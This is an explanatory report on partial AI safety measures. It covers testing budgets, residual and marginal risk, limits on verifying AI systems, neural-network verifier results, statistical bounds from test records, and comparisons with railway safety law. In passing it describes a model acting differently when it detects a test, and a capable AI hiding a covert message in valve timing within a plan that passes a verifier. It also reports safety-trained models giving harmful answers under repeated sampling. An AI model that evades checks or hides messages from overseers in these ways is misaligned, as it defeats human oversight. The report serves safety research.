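# Partial safety measures for AI systems that cannot be fully verified

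## What is a partial safety measure, and when is it proportionate?

A partial safety measure is a test, rule or restriction that by design covers only some of the systems, dangers, users or places of work it could cover. Most AI safety work is partial in this way, because nobody can yet prove that a large AI system will behave safely in every situation, and checking every model and every use would cost more than any company or government has agreed to pay.

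A testing office with a fixed budget may have to choose between testing a few models deeply and testing many lightly. The American government's centre for testing AI models receives $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Suppose that fifty models deserve testing. The office could spend $2 million on each of five, enough for specialists to work on a model for weeks and try to draw out its worst behaviour, but the other forty-five would go unexamined. Or it could spend $200,000 on each of the fifty to run standard sets of questions, which may miss a danger in any of them. The British office, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and at these invented prices even that would not pay for deep tests of all fifty.

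### Testing is not proof, and scope is not coverage

The office will not verify anything, however it spends its money. Verification means establishing that a system has a stated property in every case covered by the claim, by proof or by checking all the cases. For example, a person can verify that a four-digit padlock opens on only one number by trying all 10,000. Evaluation means testing a model on a finite set of tasks or inputs to estimate what it can do or how it behaves. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) treat evaluations as empirical measurements, which are uncertain and sensitive to choices such as how the tester samples the tasks. An easy test can still be worth running, because a model that plainly fails simplified hacking exercises is unlikely to manage real attacks, though a model that passes them may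 or may not be dangerous.

Scope is the set of systems, hazards, uses or sites to which a measure applies. Coverage is the share of the original risk that lies inside that scope. Scope is easy to count, but estimating coverage requires a judgement about where the risk is. For example, a measure that applies to five models out of fifty may cover most of the risk if those five are the most capable, but little of it if they are the five whose developers volunteered. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) criticise current methods for often relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter most. If those assumptions aren't documented, an outsider can see what a developer tested but can't tell how much of the risk the tests covered.

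### Four ways of being partial

A measure can be partial because it covers only some **models**. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, designates Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. That level requires stronger safeguards (technical or access restrictions that keep users from using a deployed model for a given harmful purpose). The requirement doesn't apply to models below that level. European law similarly requires only providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks.

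A safety measure can be partial in the **hazards** it guards against. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, concentrates on three areas of capability, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The article also gives five conditions that a danger has to meet: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A grave danger that nobody knows how to measure would therefore not qualify. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, says company frameworks typically deal with a narrow subset of severe and irreversible risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria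 and found that most companies came near zero on commitments to look for risks not already on their lists.

A partial measure can also cover only some uses or users. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, only approved partners got access when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. This restriction keeps out the general public, but it doesn't stop a partner from misusing the model or a thief from using a partner's account.

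Finally, a measure may reach only some **companies or sites**. AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company hand anything over. It tested Astra before release but did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic withheld from every organisation outside the United States. By October, the institute was examining the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to the British AI minister (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The scope of British testing therefore shrank and grew within weeks, more because of access than because of how dangerous each model was.

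These limits compound. If a test is applied to models that carry 80% of the risk, and covers only hazards that account for half of the risk from those models, it covers 40% of the total risk.

### How much risk is left

Quantifying coverage requires a definition of risk. Baseline risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the harm it would do, summed over all possible events. For example, a 2% chance per year of an incident costing $500 million gives a baseline risk of $10 million a year. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk over time, defines risk in this way, as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, and builds on a definition from the American standards institute NIST. Risk depends on more than the model, since it can change with the data, the computing power or the conditions of deployment.

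A measure splits that risk in two. The part outside its scope stays as it was. Of the part inside, the measure removes some share, which is its effectiveness. Residual risk is what remains on both sides of the line:

residual risk = baseline risk × (1 − coverage × effectiveness)

Suppose a developer screens the 10% of uses that carry 70% of the risk, say requests about intrusion tools and pathogens, and the screening removes 90% of the risk in those uses. This removes 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the total risk and leaves 37%, or $3.7 million of the original $10 million a year. Of the remaining 37 percentage points, 30 come from unscreened uses and 7 from screening failures, so even a perfect filter would leave 30% of the risk. If the developer applied the same filter to a random 10% of uses instead, it would cover 10% of the risk and remove 9%, leaving 91%.

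The same calculation works for the office with $10 million. A test removes no risk unless someone acts on the result, so effectiveness here includes the repairs that follow. Suppose deep testing removes 90% of the risk in a model and light testing removes 40%. If the five chosen models carry 70% of all the risk, deep testing leaves 37% and light testing of all fifty leaves 60%. If the risk is spread evenly over the fifty, deep testing leaves 91% and light testing leaves 60%. Deep testing removes more risk when the five carry more than about 44% of the total (0.4 divided by 0.9). The office therefore needs to know how concentrated the risk is, which is hard to know before testing.

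The formula is only as reliable as its inputs, and some of them are very weak. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no relevant historical data on which to base estimates for loss of control over an AI system. The formula also assumes that the risk outside the scope stays the same, but some harmful activity may move there (displacement).

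### What "proportionate" means

In ordinary speech, a safety measure is proportionate if it suits its aim, no equally effective alternative is less burdensome, and its burdens do not clearly outweigh its benefits. European law turns roughly these conditions into a formal test, and the British rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") gives safety extra weight in the last one. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) applies the everyday idea to AI by sorting systems into tiers based on expected harm and setting each tier's precautions in advance.

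In the example above, the screening prevents $6.3 million of expected harm a year, which easily justifies a cost of $1 million but not $8 million. That result depends largely on the value assigned to the harm, and the $500 million cost of an incident was an estimate. If the estimate were $1 billion, the benefit would double to $12.6 million and easily justify the $8 million cost.

In American aviation the regulator, not companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues note. AI developers mostly set their own limits, and rarely do so publicly. All twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A company that states no tolerance still accepts some level of risk through the precautions it chooses, but outsiders have no standard to check that choice against. Constantin (2026),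 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of one such precaution, OpenAI's new monitoring, at about 20% of compute. Whether that is too much or too little depends on the harm it avoids, much of which would fall on people outside the company.

Developers know their systems best and can gain customers and staff from a good safety record, so there is a case for leaving the judgement with them. But a firm that pays the whole cost of a safeguard and would suffer only part of the harm has a reason to value safety less than the public would. Competition adds to the pressure. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for common standards, partly so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. A regulator would also have to make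 a value judgement. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European Commission's AI Office, accept that the final balance between how informative an evaluation is and what it costs is a normative judgement, even with good science behind it.

People also disagree about whether a partial measure is a step toward a fuller one or a substitute for it. Mougan and colleagues describe testing that begins with cheap methods, such as multiple-choice questions, and moves to more demanding ones where the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. The office could do the same by spending $40,000 on a quick test of each of the fifty models, $2 million in all, and the other $8 million on deep tests of the four that look worst. This would probably work better than either of the original plans, provided the quick tests can identify the right four.

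A quick look at fifty models is a stage, rather than a substitute for further work, if it has a stated trigger for the next step and money to pay for it. The initial work is the same either way. Company frameworks are often weak on the trigger. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" applied to actions as serious as pausing development, promises to develop precautions instead of specific precautions, and revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear reason. They studied only documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. A substitute can also be reasonable when the remaining risk is small and the next step is expensive. But a company or government shouldn't present a substitute as a stage, because the public then accepts the gap as temporary.

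### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Risk managers call the level of risk before any precautions *inherent* risk (the baseline risk in the formula above) and the level afterwards *residual* risk. AI developers increasingly also use *marginal* risk, the risk that a model adds relative to some chosen baseline. "Baseline risk" has a different meaning in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), where it is the risk that would exist if nobody used language models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the term in much the same way for cybercrime. Under this definition, marginal risk is what AI adds to the baseline.

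Marginal risk, the risk a system adds compared with an alternative, is useful to assess because catastrophes are rare, which makes total risk hard to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that a comparison can be meaningful even when the total is uncertain. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces, because the correct answers needed to score either one are often unavailable. Marginal risk also matters for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, but a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm later modification could do.

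The estimate of how much risk a model adds depends on the baseline. Developers variously compare a model with human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous model or a competitor's. Suppose that some kind of cyberattack caused $100 million of expected harm a year before modern AI, causes $140 million now that several capable models are on the market, and would cause $145 million after one more release. Annual expected harm after the release would be $45 million higher than before modern AI, but only $5 million higher than it is today. Both figures are correct, so a developer who is free to choose the baseline can make the same release look alarming or trivial.

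*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how, with a moving baseline, the total risk becomes unacceptable while each model looks safe as an increment. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% over the one before raise it by 63% altogether. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" when developers of open-weight models measure each release against the last. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms because percentages can also hide the size of an increase. For example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

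The most contentious baseline is competitors' models. As of October 2025, Williams and colleagues found six companies whose frameworks referred to it, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It could let a company relax its precautions once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework said the company would do so only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase, and that it would stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning has some force, because strong safeguards on one model prevent little harm if people can use a similar model with weaker ones. But it assumes that the number of people using weakly protected models doesn't matter, and for harms such as bad medical advice it plainly does. It also assumes that the company knows how capable and how well protected the rival's model is,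 which companies struggle to establish even for their own models.

A participant in *marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects to the concept of marginal risk because it excuses risks nobody should take. Simple arithmetic supports this worry. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 99.2%. With only two developers, it would be 96%. Each of the three can therefore truthfully claim to add just 3.2 percentage points to the risk.

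## Why can an AI system not be fully verified?

Full verification of a large AI system faces logical, computational and statistical obstacles. No single method can correctly verify every possible program. Existing methods can prove only narrow properties of particular neural networks, mostly small ones. A developer who relies on testing instead needs an enormous number of clean results to rule out a rare failure. It matters which obstacle a developer faces, because restricting what a system can do avoids the logical one, while better tools continue to reduce the computational one.

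### What the impossibility results prove

The logical obstacle goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this result to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which of them may run. Suppose the only rule is that a program must never perform one forbidden action. The assistant could submit a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. It would pass any test we could run today, since nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but no gatekeeper can certify it without a proof of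 the conjecture.

The theorem is more general than Goldbach's problem, which someone may solve one day. Pérez-Acle proves that no finite rulebook can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones if it must back each approval with evidence a machine can check in finite time. If a program takes a forbidden action, watching it will eventually reveal this, because the action happens at a definite step. But a program that has behaved for a thousand steps may misbehave on the next. For a rule such as "always answer eventually", watching can't even establish a violation, because a program that has not answered yet may still do so.

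Adding rules does not make every safe program certifiable. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, about as long as the rulebook, that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Any such certificate would therefore be false, so the rulebook can't supply it. The search never ends, and the program never performs the forbidden action.

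If programs may run for only an hour, a gatekeeper can check each one by running it in isolation for an hour. However, a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this on every program, because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. The same argument applies to real computers, which have finite memory. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so a perfect check is possible in principle but would take far too long.

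Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, combines older theorems to reach a similar conclusion about a fixed system, meaning one that does not change while somebody examines it. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so an AI system could be safe without a proof existing in the framework its developers chose. Considering only finite hardware does not remove the problem. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure, so no procedure can supply certificates for all possible finite machines at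 once.

Gumbau Mezquita assumes that a general AI can compute anything a general-purpose computer can, and that it can modify itself without limit. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property that holds today will still hold after the system's next modification.

A different argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) treats each interaction with an AI system as a record of the input, the output and the policy that applies. It assumes that there are so many records that comply with the policy that some must be complex. For a very large number n, a verifier cannot prove that a particular record complies and has complexity greater than n. If it could, a short program could go through all possible proofs in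 order, stop at the first one of this kind and print the record. That program would need little more than the verifier's rules and the number n, so it would be much shorter than n bits, contradicting the proof that no program that short can print the record.

Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records beyond a certain complexity is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem shows only that such a verifier cannot prove that a record is both compliant and that complex, and Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that it cannot prove the complexity. Compliance alone may be easy to prove. If the policy is that a reply must not contain a certain password, a simple program can check any reply, however long or random. Hasan's practical advice, to attach a proof of compliance to each output, doesn't depend on the stronger conclusion.

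These results concern methods that must work for every program, or for every case of unlimited complexity, so they don't show that a particular, restricted system is impossible to verify. Many individual programs are easy to verify, such as one that prints one word and stops, which anyone can see will never delete a file. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that narrow systems can have lasting certificates, and that checking one fixed finite structure at one moment is possible, though it may take impractically long. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical. This is only partly reassuring, since attackers look for such cases, but it does mean that the theorems can't be used to estimate how often a real gatekeeper would fail.

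A language model with fixed parameters and a limit on the length of its inputs and outputs is a finite object, so logic doesn't rule out verifying it. The difficulty is the number of possible inputs. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible prompts of ten tokens. A computer that checked a billion billion prompts per second would need more than a hundred trillion times the age of the universe to check them all.

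### What verifiers of neural networks can prove today

A formal verifier checks a whole region of inputs at once, such as all the images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. It calculates upper and lower limits on the values that each layer of the network can produce. If the limits on the last layer rule out a wrong answer, the verifier has proved that the network answers correctly for every image in the region. If the limits are too loose to rule one out, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

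*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that checking whether an AI system's policy is safe is coNP-complete, which means no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. One bad input is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but showing that it is safe may require ruling out exponentially many. The preprint also concludes that safe AI through machine learning is logically impossible, which doesn't follow. A worst-case result gives little idea of how often verifiers succeed on actual networks, and there is direct evidence on that.

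An annual competition tests rival verifiers on hardware of equal cost. In the 2025 edition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), participants had to fix their tools' settings before the final test sets became public. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Some of the networks had only a few hundred parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the largest, an image classifier, had 138 million.

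The 94% is a high score on problems that organisers and participants choose so that verifiers have some hope of solving them within a time limit. A simple tool built as a teaching baseline settled 46% of them, and almost a third of the problems came from a single set with a limit of 20 seconds each. The best tool still cannot settle some harder problems. The competition's winning verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems about six image classifiers that had been trained to be provably stable against small changes. It ran out of time on 5% of the problems, and on 14% for the worst network. One of these classifiers labelled 84% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove that the label was both correct and stable for only 66%.

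The properties are also narrow. Many of the problems concern local robustness, meaning that the network's answer does not change when the input changes slightly. One set considers a camera that moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another concerns 45 small networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs, such as the positions and speeds of the aircraft, so engineers can write down which advice would be wrong in a given region of inputs. A proof is valuable because it covers every point in that region, not only the ones somebody thought to test.

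Even the set closest to chatbots is far from verifying a large language model. It tests whether a classifier recognises, for example, that a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines a network of about 4,000 parameters that sorts those lists. The proof covers every list inside a box drawn around some known rewordings of a sentence. It doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or rewordings that fall outside the box. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 8 billion parameters, nearly 60 times as many as the largest network in the competition. It also produces open-ended text, for which "the same answer" is much harder to define.

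Even a finished proof can be wrong if the software that produced it has errors. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples from the verifier that came fourth in a competition. Verifiers also tend to assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round their numbers, so a result very close to the boundary between passing and failing can change with the software that runs the network. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

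### The difficulty of defining "safe"

A verifier needs the property in mathematical form, such as "the label does not change if no pixel changes by more than 2 levels out of 255." The property "the model does not help anyone hurt people" is not in that form. The same explanation of a chemical reaction can help a student pass an exam or help a poisoner, and nothing in the text shows which use it will have.

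Even researchers who only want to measure harmful behaviour have to use substitutes for it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a model would explain how to make chlorine gas partly by the probability that it used the word "bleach". That is reasonable for a quick experimental measurement, but a safety rule against writing "bleach" would forbid ordinary cleaning advice and permit the same dangerous instructions in other words. A verifier could prove that a model obeyed this rule, but the proof would be little evidence that the model was safe.

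Yao goes further and argues that developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task, yet teaching a model to be safe seems to require such a list. This is partly right, but the same argument would rule out many skills that people already teach by example. Developers can also state some important rules exactly, such as that a program must not connect to the internet. They can verify those rules and rely on judgement and testing for the other parts of safety.

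### How much a clean test record establishes

Testing can't give certainty, but it can limit how common a failure is likely to be. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen query produces a harmful output. If the tests are independent, the chance that n tests in a row come out clean is (1 − p)^n. A 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

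Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no harmful outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful outputs is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a service that answers a million queries a day could still produce up to 300 harmful outputs a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests don't rule out 300. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100 million requires about 300 million clean tests. At one test per second these would take nine and a half years, and a person or an automated system would have to judge every output.

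The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the test queries come from ordinary customers and the real users include people trying to break the model, the bound applies only to the ordinary customers. The same problem arises if users change their habits after release, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. More tests of the same kind don't solve these problems.

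The expected number of failures differs from the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is 1 a day, but the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, because some days have none and others have two or more. A footnote in the paper equates the two, which is a fair approximation only when the expected number is well below 1. With 100,000 queries, for example, the expected number is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is 9.5%. The expected number is usually more useful for harms that add up, such as bad advice, while the chance of at least one matters more if a single failure would be a catastrophe.

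### Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

A model that passes a test can still fail it on another try, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same question can get a refusal ninety-nine times and a harmful answer the hundredth time, and a simple pass or fail doesn't record that probability. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models that had all had safety training, without using any special tricks to get round it. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

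Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, drew answers from that version, and then divided each answer's weight in the estimate by how many times likelier the alteration had made it. Suppose that 100 out of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and that each harmful answer was 2,000 times as likely as in the original model. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the original model is then 100/500 divided by 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

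The method needs access to the inside of the model, which developers have but outside testers usually lack. It also needs an automatic judge of harm, and even a small error rate matters greatly at this scale. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that this judge makes such errors less often, at least on Olmo's answers. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the probability for another.

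Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, dealt with the variation between queries. They estimated the probability that each test query would produce the harmful behaviour, even if it had not yet done so. They then used the ten queries with the highest probabilities to fit a line showing how the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows, and extended that line to numbers of queries they had not tested. Engineers use similar mathematics to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a century of records.

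The forecasts were tested on 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used a small set of these queries to predict the worst query in a much larger set. Of the misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Such forecasts are a large improvement on a clean test record alone, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a serious harm, and some of the errors were much larger.

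The forecasts hold only if the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. The simulated attackers in the misuse experiments also didn't learn from their failures, whereas real attackers do and may find a kind of query that the test set doesn't contain. The method can predict the effect of a hundred times more queries of a familiar kind, which is useful before a release, but it can't predict the effect of a new kind.

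Outsiders have fewer options because they see only a model's answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of extremely long replies from ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one reply in ten is long, one in ten of those is very long, and one in ten of those is extreme, the chance of an extreme reply is 1 in 1,000. A tester can estimate each step from a modest sample. But a program can measure length exactly, which is not true of harm. The prompts were also artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

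### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers think the field has given up on proof too early. Their programme, "guaranteed safe AI", would place a verifier between the AI system and the world to let through only the outputs it could prove acceptable. It doesn't try to prove anything about the inside of a large neural network. The verifier needs a world model, which describes how the surroundings respond to the system's actions, and a safety specification, which states what must not happen. Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a chemical plant and the specification requires the temperature to stay below 60 degrees. The verifier approves a plan only if the world model implies that the temperature will stay below that limit. A monitor then compares the sensor readings with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler, trusted controller if they diverge.

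The impossibility results don't rule out a gatekeeper that must never approve an unsafe plan but may reject safe ones, because it doesn't have to give the right verdict on every program. Pérez-Acle describes a similar compromise, in which the gatekeeper has a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The drawback is that some harmless and useful plans never run.

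The critic Andrew Dickson objects that a proof of this kind concerns a simplified model, not the world. The software of the Perseverance Mars lander, for instance, came with assurances against programming errors, but nobody had proved that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail. Supporters of the programme reply that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that cannot predict the exact temperature at noon may still correctly imply that it will be below 50 degrees, which is enough if the limit is 60.

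The reply works well for a cooling system, where engineers understand the physics. It is much less convincing for a general chat assistant, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers. To be correct, a cautious model of those effects would have to include the possibility that almost any useful answer might contribute to some harm, so the verifier would approve very little. The programme is therefore strongest for machines with a limited job, and its supporters' examples of early uses are railways, passenger aviation and autonomous vehicles.

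Critics also doubt that a guarantee could last long enough to be useful. Supporters answer that it need not be permanent or absolute. A verifier could establish that the chance of overheating is at most 1% over the next day, and the system could shut down or switch to its backup unless it passed a new check before the day ended. A very capable AI might also hide a harmful effect inside a plan that passes the check. For example, a proof that the temperature stays within limits doesn't rule out a message to another system encoded in the timing of the valves. The designers can add a rule against such messages only if they anticipate them.

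Building formal models takes a great deal of expert labour, and supporters expect AI to do much of it. There is now some evidence for this. A team at Stony Brook University entered the 2026 verification competition with a tool that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, wrote over two months, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The tool settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems and came second among thirteen tools. AI can therefore already help to write good verifiers, but it is harder to establish whether it can produce trustworthy world models and specifications, because there are no known correct answers to check them against.

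A related proposal is to build AI systems from components that their developers have already proved safe, and to ensure that the resulting systems always halt. According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that restricting systems to finite designs that always halt makes their safety decidable. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this works for one fixed design at a time, while a system that rewrites itself keeps producing new designs. This reply is persuasive for systems that modify themselves without restriction, but a developer could forbid every change that has not passed a new check and accept slower progress.

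Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A component that can only read medical records can't leak them, and neither can one that can only send messages, but the two together can leak every record. The developer therefore also has to prove that the combination is safe, which gets harder as the number of components grows.

Verification may be most useful for small parts of a larger system. The designers of the sentence-sorting problems in the 2026 competition suggest using small verified networks to filter what users send to a larger model. The proof would cover the filter's behaviour on a stated set of inputs, and the developer would still have to test the larger model on whatever the filter let through.

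## How do other fields justify stopping short of full coverage?

Railways and customs services also have to decide how much to spend on safety when fuller protection is available but expensive. In the 1990s Britain could have installed equipment that stops nearly every train about to run past a red signal, but it chose a cheaper system that stops only some of them in time. American law requires customs officers to scan every shipping container before it leaves a foreign port, yet in 2016 they were still taking images of only about one in twenty. Both cases depend on comparing cost with the reduction in risk, and British safety law has explicit rules for doing so.

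### Putting a price on a death prevented

British officials use a "value of preventing a fatality" to compare money with safety. It is the total that many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not the worth of any particular person. If 100,000 people each paid £15.90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would pay £1.59 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) gives £1.59 million as the official British value for 2009.

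The benefit of a safety measure is the number of deaths it should prevent multiplied by this value, plus the value of the injuries, damage and delays it avoids. Dividing the benefit by the cost gives the benefit-cost ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means that each pound spent yields fifty pence of benefit.

The value is uncertain because people's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004) cites questionnaire estimates that range from £50,000 to £8.25 million in 1987 prices.

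### "As low as reasonably practicable"

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject any safety measure that cost more than its benefits were worth, but British law requires more of employers. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires them to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety managers usually express this as reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The main interpretation of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 court case about the death of a coal miner. One of the judges, Lord Asquith, compared the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer could stop only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

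Suppose a machine guard would prevent one death over its lifetime, a benefit of £1.59 million. If it costs £1 million, the factory should install it under either test. If it costs £3 million, the ordinary test rejects it, but ALARP would probably require it, because a cost less than twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. At £100 million, the factory could refuse. The law does not specify where the cutoff falls between those last two costs. As Evans points out, nobody wants to break a safety law, so this uncertainty encourages managers and lawyers to accept measures with benefit-to-cost ratios well below 1.

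Evans thinks the extra weight on safety made sense in 1949 but is no longer needed. There was then no official value of preventing a fatality, and the only figures available were compensation payments. The miner's widow received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices, and the official value in 2009 was about 60 times as high. The railway regulator replies that Parliament would have used different words in 1974 if it had wanted a different test. Apart from compensation, the extra weight is also justified because the employer makes the estimate and pays for the guard, while somebody else runs the risk.

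ALARP applies only below an upper limit. Above it, a risk is intolerable, and the operator must reduce it or stop the activity, whatever the cost. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, puts the limit at roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Close to the limit, operators should be willing to spend more to prevent each death. According to a July 2002 written answer in Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, the railway industry valued preventing a death at £3.46 million for accidents with several deaths or for risks "close to intolerable", compared with £1.14 million for roads.

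### The cost of the next accident prevented

In the late 1980s British Rail, the state railway, planned to install Automatic Train Protection (ATP) across its network. ATP continuously monitors a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver is going too fast for the track or the signals ahead. Individual drivers very rarely missed a red signal, but across the country drivers missed more than 500 a year, usually without an accident. In 1989 an official inquiry into a crash at Clapham Junction in London recommended installing ATP on a large part of the network within five years.

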